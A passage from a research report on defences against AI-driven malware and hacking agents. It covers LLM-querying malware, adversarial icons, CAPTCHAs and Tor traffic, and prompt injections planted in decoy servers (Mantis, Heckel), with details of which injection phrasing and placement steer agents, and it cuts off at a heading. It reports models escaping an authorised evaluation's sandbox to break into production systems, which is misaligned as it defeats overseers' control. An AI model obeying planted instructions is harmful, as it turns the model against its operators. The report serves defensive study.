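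The attackers could also have done some of the harm without a language model. LAMEHUG as written needs the model's replies, and a faulty reply would make it run a command that fails or collects the wrong files. But Splunk intercepted the replies to two of the prompts and found commands that use ordinary Windows tools to list system details and copy files. The attackers could have written those commands into the program themselves. Cato Networks (2025), another security company, judged LAMEHUG to be a proof of concept in which the attackers were exploring what a language model could add.

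Defenders can interfere with the malware's connection to the model more easily than with the model's input. Cato Networks estimated that the attackers used about 270 access tokens for Hugging Face, and the malware can't query the model once Hugging Face has revoked them. Splunk offers a rule that raises an alert when a Windows command-line program looks up the relevant Hugging Face address. Both methods work no matter how well the model resists adversarial examples.

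Other early examples had a similar design. MalTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it. PromptLock runs an open-weight OpenAI model locally to write its scripts, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Revoking an API key would not stop PromptLock because its model runs locally, but a model that large is hard to hide on an ordinary computer.

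Traffic that looks like a conversation with a language model can also mislead defenders. The internet company Akamai analysed malware that contacted an address like those chat models use, but sent an encoded string instead of the normal request fields. Apparently the malware was using the format as camouflage and there was no language model at the other end, so planted text would have no effect on it.

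### CLOSEDQUORUM

Most malware that needs instructions gets them from a command-and-control server, a machine through which the attacker sends orders. Defenders can find the server's address and block it. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows program that has no such server and uses commercial language models to choose its next action. The program, which Talos named CLOSEDQUORUM, is designed to steal login credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

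CLOSEDQUORUM starts by collecting a few facts about the computer. Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*, an IT company's summary of the Talos analysis, lists the computer's name, the type and number of its processors, the version of Windows and whether the user is an administrator. The malware inserts these facts into a fixed prompt, along with the name of a target process (a running program), which it updates every cycle. It then sends the prompt to up to four models in turn, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google.

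Each model has to pick one of four actions:

- "steal" starts three functions that take credentials and other data.
- "inject" hides malicious code inside another program.
- "persist" makes the malware survive a restart.
- "move" does nothing in the version that Talos analysed, because its author had not written the code for it.

The malware takes the action with the most votes from its models. If two actions tie, it gives priority to DeepSeek's choice, then Qwen's, Mistral's and Gemini's (Markovic, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, 2026). If no model gives a usable answer, the malware waits and tries again (Decipher, *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality*, 2026).

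Talos learned all this from static analysis. The public build contained placeholders instead of keys for the four services, so Talos did not see a complete run. It also has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a real victim. Two findings suggest that the program is more than an exercise. Development builds show how the author would insert working keys, and Talos followed traces in the program to posts about credit-card fraud on criminal forums.

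A defender controls a little of what these models read, and the attacker controls the rest of the prompt. The owner of a computer can change its name, and might be able to influence the target process by running a program with a chosen name. But a computer name has no spaces and holds a few words at most, which leaves little room for an instruction or a believable false story.

Changing a model's answer might not help much either. Three of the four actions are harmful, so tricking a model into choosing "persist" instead of "steal" only changes the order of events. Even if planted text made the winning action random, the chance of getting "move" five times in a row would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so the malware would almost certainly do something harmful within five cycles. The defender would need to make "move" win the vote every time, or make all the models fail for as long as the malware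 keeps querying them.

Fetterman lists several weaknesses deduced from the design's code, including refusals by the providers, limits on the number of queries, badly formed answers and the predictable way of breaking ties. Decipher reports no experiment that planted misleading input to see how the votes changed. Splunk reports none for LAMEHUG, whose fixed prompts would leave nothing on the victim's computer to alter. The 35% success rate that Talos measured for text aimed at AI analysts is a poor substitute for such experiments, because those analysts read much longer passages and had a different task.

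Talos recommends detecting this malware by its behaviour. Many legitimate programs contact one of these AI services, but few contact several of them while also reading the part of Windows that holds login credentials or injecting code into other programs.

### NIK C2 and stolen data

Raghuprasad (2026) described NIK C2, a newer program that gives a human operator control of an infected Windows computer. The operator can record keystrokes, extract stored passwords, and send any prompt to an OpenAI model through the victim's machine. The operator can therefore use the model to analyse stolen data during the same session, whereas attackers used to take the data away and sort through it later. Raghuprasad argues that defenders lose the time this delay used to give them.

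Talos found several versions of the program in circulation and a live server for it, and concluded with moderate confidence that the program is fully functional. That is better evidence of real use than Talos has for CLOSEDQUORUM, although a live server does not show how many victims there were or how often the operators used the model.

A defender could put misleading material where NIK C2 would collect it, and the model might then give the operator a bad analysis. But the harm hardly depends on that analysis, because the operator already has the keystrokes and passwords and can read them, lock the victim's screen and demand a ransom without the model. LAMEHUG, by contrast, runs whatever its model returns, but the model receives no data from the victim.

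### How much of this malware exists

About a year after LAMEHUG appeared, Fetterman reviewed the public record and found roughly nine named families of malware that used AI, some of them research prototypes, though he had expected a boom. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that he found about 20 more examples while developing CAIRN, the Talos toolkit.

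CAIRN searches descriptions of files without downloading or running the files. It looks for traces such as embedded prompts, the addresses of AI services and the opening characters of access keys, which Fetterman calls cognitive artifacts. It has up to 24 search filters and sorts the results into three tiers. Files in the lowest tier merely contain AI-related text. Files in the middle tier contain a combination of traces that suggests the malware uses AI when it runs. The highest tier is for confirmed, named malware families.

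The method works because malware authors tend not to hide these traces. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, a conference talk, identified the same habit of writing prompts and keys directly into the program. But an author can hide them, and one version of LAMEHUG encoded its prompt. CAIRN would also probably miss an attack in which the model runs on the attacker's computer and leaves no file on the victim's. The counts are therefore likely to be too low.

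The published figures may include malware that has no model to fool. Fetterman defines AI-integrated malware to include programs that target or exploit AI systems, which would cover a script that only carries a message to an AI analyst. The figures suggest that there are at most a few dozen examples of malware that contains or queries a model, with very few confirmed attacks.

### Intrusions run by an attacking agent

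An attacking agent usually works from outside the victim's network and needs no special malware. Its harness runs a command and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next command. The results include file lists, server replies and error messages. Once the agent has access to the network, most of that text comes from machines the defender owns.

In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed an intrusion of this kind. According to Biasini's summary, AI models were taking part in an authorised evaluation, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, when they escaped from their isolated environment. They then found and combined real vulnerabilities to break into production systems and reach their objective. Nobody had directed them to attack those systems, so the case is good evidence of what current models can do but offers little evidence of how criminals use them.

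Biasini thought attackers would eventually supply the malicious intent. At least one seems to have done so already, on a small scale. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, reported that month on a man who used Google's command-line AI tool to build a network of hijacked computers. He had told the model that he was an authorised security tester, and it accepted this. A model that accepts a false statement about its user might also accept false statements about the network it is attacking, but this needs to be tested separately because models may treat a user's words and a server's replies differently.

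A fully autonomous intrusion depends on the model at every step. If the agent misreads a reply, it may waste time, attack the wrong machine or give up. It may also notice the failure and try another route, which LAMEHUG cannot do. Human attackers can limit the effect of such errors by watching the agent and correcting it. Fetterman writes that agent-assisted intrusions have become common, but that a person still chooses the targets and guides the work.

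### What each model reads

LAMEHUG, CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2 have separate rows because all three query language models but differ in what they send.

| Kind | What the model reads | Who controls it | If the model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware written with AI | Requests for code | The attacker | The code may be faulty, but the attacker can correct it |
| Malware that recognises its target (DeepLocker) | Faces, sounds, locations or system details | Partly the victim, who doesn't know which detail matters | The key is wrong and the payload stays locked |
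| Malware that navigates by vision (Yu and colleagues' prototype) | The screen | Largely the computer's owner | It clicks on the wrong thing or uses a route that needs no recognition |
| Malware that queries a language model: LAMEHUG | Fixed text inside the malware | The attacker | A command fails or collects the wrong data |
| Malware that queries a language model: CLOSEDQUORUM | A fixed prompt with a few facts about the computer | Mostly the attacker; the owner can change some of the facts | It usually takes a different harmful action, or waits and tries again |
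| Malware that queries a language model: NIK C2 | The operator's prompts and stolen data | The operator writes the prompts; the defender can influence the data | The operator gets a poor analysis but keeps the data |
| Intrusion run by an attacking agent | The results of its own commands | Largely the defender, once the agent is inside | It wastes time, stops or tries another route |

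## Altering icons, CAPTCHAs and traffic so that an attacker's model misreads them

Malware that uses image recognition to navigate a computer depends on pictures that the computer's owner can change. Yu and colleagues tried altering browser icons in 2019, and other researchers have tried altering CAPTCHAs and network traffic. In most of these tests, the defence looks strong until the attacker trains the model on the altered inputs.

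### The browser-icon experiment

The prototype malware had to open a browser on a Windows 10 computer and log in to the victim's account on Blackboard, a learning platform for universities, using details the victim had saved. It looked for the icons of Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Opera, and needed to find only one. It searched the taskbar first, then minimised all the windows and searched the desktop.

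Yu and colleagues trained an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises and gives a confidence score. A script made about 200 training pictures for each browser by pasting its icon onto a screen image, using the small taskbar icon for half and the larger desktop icon for the rest. On four test screenshots, the detector's average confidence was above 95% for every icon except Chrome's taskbar icon, which it once mistook for Opera's. Template matching, an older technique that slides a stored picture across the screen to find the closest match, was much less consistent.

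They then altered the icons with the fast gradient sign method in two ways. In the "resize" version, they enlarged the icon, perturbed it and shrank it again. In the "pad and crop" version, they surrounded the icon with background colour, perturbed the whole picture and cut the icon out. For comparison, they tried several kinds of random noise, including Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. Its standard deviation (SD) gives the typical size of the change.

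| Icon | Unaltered | Gradient method, resize | Gradient method, pad and crop | Weaker Gaussian noise | Stronger Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 97–99% | Not recognised | 77% | 81–85% (SD 20) | Not recognised (SD 25) |
| Edge | 97–99% | Not recognised | 67% | 82% (SD 15) | Not recognised (SD 20) |
| Firefox | 97–99% | Not recognised | 75–80% | 86% (SD 15) | 75% (SD 20) |
| Opera | 97–99% | 75–80% | 65% | 75% (SD 3) | Not recognised (SD 4) |

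These percentages are the detector's confidence, not how often the malware would find the icon. A program that clicks on anything scoring above 50% would still find all four of the pad-and-crop icons. With a threshold of 70%, it would miss Edge and Opera. The resize version hid three of the four icons, but a computer with Opera installed would still be exposed, because the malware needs only one browser.

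Hiding all four icons would not have stopped the prototype either, because its fallback was to type the web address into the start menu, which opened the page in the default browser. Other software can also read the records Windows keeps of installed programs. Altered icons therefore protect only against malware whose author gave it no other way to open a browser.

### How strong the icon evidence is

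The results for random noise cast doubt on those for the gradient method. In the linear classifier at the start of this report, random changes had about a hundredth of the effect of chosen ones. Here, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4, presumably on the usual 255-step scale, hid the Opera icon, which the resize version had failed to hide. Yu and colleagues don't report ε, so the sizes of the two changes can't be compared exactly, and shrinking the icon may have blurred away part of the perturbation. Still, the detector seems fragile to almost any change, probably because it was trained on clean copies of the same few icons. A detector trained on more varied pictures might have withstood both the noise and the gradient method.

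Other kinds of noise also worked, but they made the icons look worse. The stronger setting of Poisson noise, which imitates the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light, hid all four icons from the model but left them looking very noisy. Speckle noise hid three, but Yu and colleagues ruled it out because it overwhelmed the Chrome and Firefox icons.

The defenders also had advantages that they would lack in practice. Besides assuming shared training data, Yu and colleagues seem to have computed the perturbations on the malware's own detector. They tested one detector and four icons, and never retrained the detector on the altered versions. They judged for themselves, without a user test, whether people could still recognise the icons. They call the countermeasures "temporary", which is fair. The experiment shows that perturbing an icon can hide it from one particular detector, but not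 whether this would work against a detector that the defender has never seen.

### Adversarial CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, suit this kind of defence better than a desktop does. The website's owner makes the picture, and a bot that misreads it has no equivalent of the start menu, which malware on a desktop can use to open a program when it misreads the icon.

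Shi and colleagues started with CAPTCHAs made of four handwritten digits. LeNet, a small neural network, solved 95.9% of them, but none after the researchers perturbed the digits with existing attack methods. For one of these methods, a bot's owner could bring LeNet's success back to 94.2% by smoothing the picture and then turning every pixel black or white. A solver can discard everything else in the picture because only the shapes of the digits matter.

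Shi and colleagues therefore changed the shapes slightly. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The broad patterns carry the overall shape of a digit and the fine ones carry its edges. They altered only the fine patterns and converted the result back into a picture. Each of these changes affects the whole picture, which makes it harder to filter out. They could also make the changes much larger than most attacks on image models do, because they aimed for changes that people would tolerate rather than changes that people wouldn't notice.

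None of five solvers could read more than 0.01% of the new CAPTCHAs without cleaning the images. With cleaning, the best result was 38.5%. Shi and colleagues then used adversarial training to teach a solver, LeNet, to read altered CAPTCHAs. It solved between 21% and 28% after training on CAPTCHAs made with other models, and between 39% and 49% when the training data also included CAPTCHAs made with the defender's own model.

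Shi and colleagues argue that this training would be expensive, because the bot's owner has to guess how the website made its puzzles and collect enough source pictures. That seems optimistic, because the website shows its puzzles to every visitor, and the owner can save them and pay people to label them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not stop people who are paid to solve the puzzles directly.

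The 49% also understates how well the trained solver could read individual digits. It has to get all four right, so a success rate of 48.6% corresponds to about 83.5% on each digit (0.835⁴ ≈ 0.486). Using six digits would lower the success rate to about 34%, though people also make more mistakes on longer puzzles. A bot that can make three attempts has about an 86% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. Halving a bot's success rate therefore does little unless the website also limits the number of attempts.

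The alterations were harder to filter out of puzzles made from photographs, because colour and texture help to identify an object and a solver can't discard them. Three networks solved between 52% and 64% of the ordinary photo puzzles but at most 26% of the altered ones, or at most 33% after filtering. Shi and colleagues did not test retrained solvers on photographs, because the training would have required too much computing.

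### CAPTCHAs since 2025

The solvers in that study recognised one digit or object at a time. Current models can read the puzzle's instructions, look at the whole page and carry out several steps. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents that use models like these on puzzles that involve dragging, sliding, counting and clicking on things in the right order. The best agents scored 53.3 percentage points lower than people.

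That result dates from May 2025, and the gap has probably narrowed, because models are much better now and researchers have begun to train them on this task. Earlier solvers of this kind prompted commercial models, which was expensive. *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes 16,000 automatically generated puzzles of eight types, annotated with the relevant parts of each picture and the steps towards the answer, so that developers can train their own models. *CaptchaArena* (2026) is another large dataset for training agents on interactive puzzles. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) discusses solvers that learn from every encounter, which means they can also use each altered puzzle as a training example.

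Perturbations may still have some effect. Jia and colleagues' altered pictures misled current commercial models in most of their tests, but those models were shown each picture only once, with no indication that it might be altered. A website can also use larger perturbations than Jia and colleagues did, since visitors only have to tolerate them. However, *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) points out that known defences against adversarial examples also work against altered CAPTCHAs.

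Websites can use other checks besides the puzzle. According to Shi and colleagues, Google's reCAPTCHA first examines a visitor's earlier activity and shows a puzzle only when the result is uncertain. Being able to read pictures doesn't help a model pass that first check.

### Hiding which websites a person visits

The Tor network hides which websites a person visits by encrypting the traffic and passing it through three volunteer-run relays. Someone watching the user's connection can still see when packets of data go in and out, and each website produces a fairly distinctive pattern of packets. In website fingerprinting, the eavesdropper trains a model to recognise these patterns. With about 100 possible sites, the best models identify the right one about 98% of the time.

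As in the case Yu and colleagues had in mind, a hostile model reads data that the defender partly controls, although no malware is involved here. The allowed changes are limited, as they were for altered malware. The defender can add dummy packets or delay real ones, but dropping a real packet would only force the sender to transmit it again.

Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019), in *Mockingbird*, first tried an established method for making adversarial examples. It increased traffic by 62% and reduced the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting, one of the strongest attacks, from 98% to 3%, even though they had computed the changes on a simpler network. But when they retrained Deep Fingerprinting on traffic protected in the same way, its accuracy rose to 97%.

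Rahman and colleagues consider the second test the realistic one. Tor's code is public, so an eavesdropper can run the defence, record as much protected traffic as they like and train a model on it. A test that never retrains the attacker's model, like the one on browser icons, measures only how well a defence works before attackers adapt to it.

Mockingbird makes its changes to traffic random so that they are hard for an attacker's model to learn. It treats a visit as a series of bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. It selects some recorded visits to other sites at random, picks the one most similar to the real visit, and lengthens the real visit's bursts step by step to resemble it. Suppose the real visit has bursts of 3, 8, 2 and 10 packets, and the recorded one has bursts of 5, 6, 4 and 12. Mockingbird can lengthen the first, third and fourth bursts but can't shorten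 the second. If it lengthened those three to match the recording, the result would be 5, 8, 4 and 12, or 29 packets instead of 23. It normally stops earlier, once the defender's model is less than 1% confident of the true site. If it stops making progress, it picks a new recording to imitate and continues from the bursts it has already lengthened.

The defender uses the model only to decide when to stop changing the traffic. The randomly chosen visit sets the direction of the changes, so two visits to the same site look different, and an eavesdropper who trains a model on protected traffic has much less of a pattern to learn.

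Mockingbird increased traffic by 58% and limited two retrained attacks to between 35% and 62% accuracy on 95 sites. The two lower results, 35% and 42%, came from tests in which the defender's model had learned from the sites being imitated. Without that training, the attacks reached 58% and 62%, which Rahman and colleagues regard as the better estimate of the defence's security. The abstract gives a range of 42% to 58%, which omits the defence's worst result, 62%.

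Mockingbird works much better than the defence against which the attack was right 97% of the time, but random guessing would be right only about 1% of the time, so the eavesdropper still learns a lot. The true site was among the attack's ten best guesses in 87% to 92% of tests. An eavesdropper who watched someone visit the same site on five days, and kept only the sites that appeared among the ten guesses every time, could single out the right one in 27% to 36% of tests. In these tests the user visits only sites on the eavesdropper's list, which favours the attacker.

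Rahman and colleagues tested Mockingbird on recorded traffic and list several obstacles to using it. It needs a page's whole traffic pattern in advance, so Tor would need a database of recent patterns. One of the relays would have to add some of the dummy packets. Generating the changes took about half a second for most sites, but the test used a dedicated graphics processor.

Attacks have also improved. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, report an attack that was on average 8.9% more accurate against the leading defences than the best earlier attack. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, still list adversarial perturbation as one of the main types of defence, and note that these defences often need extra bandwidth and time.

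### Screen-reading agents

An attacker today could use a screen-reading agent to operate a victim's screen, without having to train an icon detector. The agent takes screenshots and a plain-language instruction, and returns clicks and keystrokes. It was probably trained on browser icons in many sizes and styles, so noise that made the 2019 detector fail may not work on it.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added icons to screenshots without changing the icon the agent should click. They knew the agent's instruction and the correct icon for each screenshot. A language model suggested up to three extra icons and where to put them, and a program pasted in matching icons from a library of real ones. The added icons could not cover the correct icon or look too much like it. If the agent still clicked in the right place, they kept the most promising version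 and added more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in their main comparison, missed its target at least once on 22% of the screens, compared with about 3% when the extra icons were random. Five smaller models missed on 29% to 40%, and some did worse. The icons misled a model almost as well when the researchers had chosen them using a different one, so a defender who can't query the attacker's agent could prepare a screen using a substitute.

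A defender could still expect a success rate far below 22%. That figure counts a screen as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked, while a defender gets only one attempt, made before the agent arrives. In the first round, at least one of three attempts misled Claude on 7% of screens, so a single attempt worked on between 2.3% and 7% of them on average. Yang and colleagues also knew exactly what the agent was looking for. And they scored only a single click, while an agent that takes a new screenshot after each step may notice that it has opened the wrong program and go back.

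Perturbed pixels can also stop working when the page around them changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, studied altered pictures that someone uploads to a website to steer other people's agents. Earlier methods tuned the picture to a fixed page, and almost none of these pictures worked once the layout and surrounding content changed. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by tuning the picture on many simulated versions of the page. They tested four openly available agents, mostly with access to the model's weights, which a defender would lack if the attacker used a commercial model.

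A desktop changes less than a shopping site, though windows still move and screens differ in size. The owner of a computer can also change everything on its screen, which gives them more freedom than the attackers in that study. Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to alter the entire screenshot, because an ordinary user of a website can't do that.

The icon defence therefore has a modern form, but the evidence for it is weak. It might occasionally make an agent miss, but none of these results suggests that it would reliably keep a current agent out of a browser.

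### DeepLocker as a hard case

Unlike the icon-clicking malware, DeepLocker has no fallback, because only the right output from its network unlocks the payload. To keep the payload locked, a perturbation would have to prevent that output every time.

Suppose each of the key's 128 bits depends on the network's output, and a perturbation of the camera picture flips each bit independently with a probability of 5%. The malware then has only a 0.14% chance (0.95¹²⁸) of getting the right key from any one picture. But it can try again with every new picture, and it needs the right key only once. Over 1,000 pictures, its chance of getting the key at least once is about 76%, so the perturbation would probably fail in the end.

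A perturbation also can't reveal what is in the payload or whom it is meant for. An analyst who has captured DeepLocker has the network but not the correct key, so a gradient search has no known output to aim for. Failed decryption attempts don't guide the search either, because a key with one wrong digit fails as completely as a random key. The masked gradients described earlier hid a useful score that an attacker could recover, but DeepLocker has no such score, so the analyst has to guess at targets.

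A defender would also find it hard to confirm that the perturbation had worked. DeepLocker stays dormant on every computer where it doesn't find its target, so a defender who had fooled it would see the same thing as someone who was never a target. Yu and colleagues point out that analysts can't study a payload that never unlocks. The perturbation might protect one person without revealing what the malware does or who else it might attack.

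### Costs to human users

Shi and colleagues tested whether their altered CAPTCHAs were harder for people, using 125 volunteers. On four-digit puzzles, the success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.0%, so about 48 more people in every 1,000 would fail at the first attempt. On photograph puzzles, success rates did not clearly differ, and people solved the altered versions faster. They had seen the ordinary versions first, so practice probably explains the speed and may also hide some of the added difficulty.

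The volunteers were not typical website users. Of the 125, 116 were 30 or younger, and none was reported to use assistive software. Blind people can't solve visual puzzles, so websites often offer an audio version. Bots can choose that version too, and Shi and colleagues cite attacks that solve audio puzzles. Altering only the pictures doesn't stop bots from using the audio version, and removing it would lock out people who need it.

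Altered icons raise a similar problem. A screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, normally relies on text labels that programs provide, so noise in an icon's pixels doesn't affect a blind user. But malware can read the same labels and find the browser without looking at the icon. Removing the labels would prevent this, but would also take them away from the people who depend on them. Someone with poor eyesight who uses a magnifier would see the noise enlarged along with the icon, and extra icons like those Yang and colleagues added would give every sighted user more to search through.

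These alterations could do the most harm to people who use an AI model to describe the screen or operate the computer for them. Additions that mislead an attacker's agent would also mislead the agent of a legitimate user, perhaps someone who can't use a mouse. A filter that altered every camera picture to confuse DeepLocker could also interfere with the face recognition that unlocks the owner's computer.

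Mockingbird makes users transfer more data and wait longer. With 58% more traffic, a 10-megabyte page becomes almost 16 megabytes, which matters most to people with slow or metered connections. The volunteers who run Tor's relays would have to carry part of the extra traffic.

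## Planting instructions for attacking language-model agents

Planted text can direct a model's next action if the model treats the text as an instruction, whereas a perturbed icon can only mislead the model about what is on the screen. In October 2024, three research teams published versions of this defence against attacking agents. They tried to trap agents, take over the computers that agents were using, and find out whether any agents were active on the internet.

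### The agent's loop

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe an attacking agent as a loop of three steps. The model plans an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning again. An agent might start by scanning a server to see which services it runs. If the reply lists a file server and a web page, the agent might try to log in to the file server, read the answer, and carry on until it reaches its goal or runs out of steps. In slightly simplified notation:

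aₜ = A(g, eₜ)

Here A is the agent, g is its goal, eₜ is what it reads from its surroundings at step t, and aₜ is the action it then takes. The defender can't change the agent or its goal. But much of eₜ comes from the defender's own machines, so the defender can edit that part and possibly change aₜ.

The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the replies, because it needs them to know whether its last command worked. The model also receives the replies in the same stretch of text as its operator's orders, which is the weakness David C described. An ordinary attack script might check a reply for a version number, but an instruction in that reply would have no effect on it.

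Agents have probably become easier to reach with planted instructions as people have become less involved in running them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and traces how these systems developed. Early systems only suggested commands, which a person typed in before copying the results back. Later ones ran the tools themselves, then divided the work among several agents, and some of the newest learn by trial and reward on practice machines. A person copying results might notice a strange message and leave it out, while software that returns results to the model automatically is more likely to pass it on.

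### How Mantis traps an agent

Mantis, a free tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, runs decoys alongside a server's real services. It is designed for defenders who don't know which model the attacker uses or which weaknesses the real services have. The two decoys in the main tests were a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with a well-known kind of database flaw. Agents tend to try these flaws early because both are common in hacking competitions, and language models' training data includes published solutions to those competitions. Mantis can also add a hidden hint that the decoy is vulnerable.

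The decoy sends an instruction only after the agent has exploited a flaw in it. According to Pasquini and colleagues, waiting helps because exploiting the flaw suggests that the visitor is hostile, and because an agent that has just made progress is easier to steer. They found that text presenting the next command as the last step of the attack worked better than text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Formatting codes hide the text from a person looking at the terminal, but the model still receives it.

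Triggering the file-server decoy is weaker evidence of hostile intent than triggering the login-page decoy. It is hard to attack a database through a login form by accident, but public file servers have long allowed anonymous logins so that anyone can download files. A curious visitor or an indexing program could therefore trigger the file-server decoy, which was also the more effective of the two.

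A defender who wants to keep the agent busy can use the passive version of Mantis. It sends the agent to a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders, with names that suggest passwords or backups. Each time the agent lists a folder, Mantis repeats the instruction to keep looking. In the tests, no agent turned back after entering the file system.

Long listings also make the attack more expensive, because most model providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Suppose each listing adds 20,000 tokens and the harness sends the model everything it has read so far at every step. Ten listings then use 20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 1.1 million tokens. A harness that cuts each request to 4,000 tokens would use 40,000. Pasquini and colleagues likewise found that their defence was most expensive for an agent that kept repeating its recent results to the model, and cheaper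 for agents that summarised or shortened them.

In the active version, the defender tries to use the agent against its operator. The planted text is designed to make the agent run a command that gives the defender remote control of the computer where the agent runs its tools. Openly asking the agent to run the command was unreliable, because the models often recognised it as malicious. Having the agent download and run a script without inspecting it worked better.

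### How well Mantis worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents on three practice machines, with ten runs for each combination of agent, model, machine and defence. They mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with further tests on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which are now old. Without a defence, the agents broke into the machines in 6 to 10 of every 10 runs. With the Mantis defence, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the defender achieved the chosen aim about 95.4% of the time.

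Most of the failures happened before the agent had read any planted instruction. Agents often made mistakes when attacking the login page, and some gave up and moved on to the real, vulnerable service. This kind of decoy therefore has to be easier to exploit than the real weakness. The researchers deliberately chose very easy machines to make this hard for Mantis. They also tried two harder machines, but the agent failed on those even without Mantis, so those tests are little evidence of how much protection Mantis adds.

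The result for the passive version is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers stopped every attack after 30 rounds and counted the defence as successful if the agent was still in the fake file system at that point. Some of those agents might have left if the attacks had continued.

The tests also don't show how much of the effect came from the planted text, because they compared Mantis with a machine that had no defence, not with one that had the same decoys but no planted instructions. An agent that spends its time on a fake file server may miss the real weakness whatever the server sends back. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies of deception include a control that is equally well secured but has no deception.

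### Appeals, orders and disguised traps

Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge thesis supervised by Adrian Weller, compared kinds of planted text. He put the text in the greeting that a decoy server sends to anyone who scans it, so an agent would read it before attacking anything. Some texts were warnings that the agent's actions were wrong, with a request to stop. Others were orders to run a command, or pointers to a supposed attack script that was really a trap. In half the tests, Heckel warned the agent that the scan results might contain a prompt injection.

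| Planted text | Agent warned? | Llama 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | No | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Appeal to stop | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Order to run a command | No | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Order to run a command | Yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Fake attack script | No | 1.5 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fake attack script | Yes | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

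With three runs in each cell, a difference of one run means little, but some differences are large. The appeals worked once in 18 runs, and the agents mostly noted that the server's greeting looked odd and turned to another service. A one-off warning, which takes an attacker almost no effort, protected GPT-4o completely from open orders but not at all from the fake script. Llama did better against the script because it tended to read the file before running it, but it often then reached its step limit, so the trap still used up its time.

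Heckel compares the agents to unskilled hackers who run any code they find. Like Pasquini and colleagues, he had more success with text that seemed to help the attack than with text that opposed it. But Heckel places his text where internet scans can pick it up, a problem Mantis avoids. Researchers and search engines run such scans constantly, and any of them that used a language model to read the results would receive the same order as an attacker.

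### Striking back

Planted text that opens a way into the attacker's computer may be illegal, whereas text that only delays an agent affects what happens on the defender's own server. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or to knowingly send a program or command and so intentionally cause unauthorised damage. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not retaliation by victims.

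The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The active version of Mantis seems to fit this description closely. A defender would probably have a weak case in arguing that the agent ran the command itself, after breaking into a server that it had no right to enter. The defender wrote the text in order to get into the other computer, and the model's compliance does not mean that the computer's owner consented.

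A counterstrike may hit a computer that does not belong to the attacker. It opens remote control on whichever machine runs the agent's commands, and intruders often work through computers they have hijacked. In the July 2026 case of the models that escaped from an authorised evaluation, a counterstrike could have hit computers whose owner had ordered no attack. It could also hit an authorised security tester, whose agent is supposed to exploit decoys.

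The attacker may lose very little even if a defender takes over the system running the agent's hacking tools. Heckel ran his agent's control software on a separate system. He considers this a realistic precaution for attackers because taking over the system with the tools doesn't expose the one with the control software. Pasquini and colleagues accept that an attacker can isolate the machine in a similar way.

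Supporters of active defence have several replies. Pasquini and colleagues argue that access to the attacker's machine would let a defender gather intelligence or shut down a whole campaign, while blocking one intrusion leaves the attacker free to try the next target. They also wait until someone exploits the decoy's flaw before striking back, which reduces the risk of harming an innocent visitor. Heckel suggests that the authorities, rather than the victim, could use the opening, which would fit the American exemption if the operation were properly authorised.

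A US bill, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, would have gone further. Introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, it would have given victims a defence against prosecution for certain steps outside their own networks, such as identifying an attacker, if they first notified the FBI. Supporters argued that prosecutions were too rare to deter attackers. Neither version became law. A defence against prosecution would also not have helped a bystander whose computer had been damaged.

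Two of the three Mantis researchers have become more cautious about striking back. They co-wrote *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which calls approaches that take over the attacker's machine "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back. Giving up the counterstrike would also have made little difference in the Mantis tests. With the file-server decoy, the passive version achieved its aim in 9 or 10 of every 10 runs, almost as often as the active one.

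Even the passive version can harm a third party. If the attacker uses a stolen access key to run the model, the key's owner pays for the 1.1 million tokens.

### CHeaT

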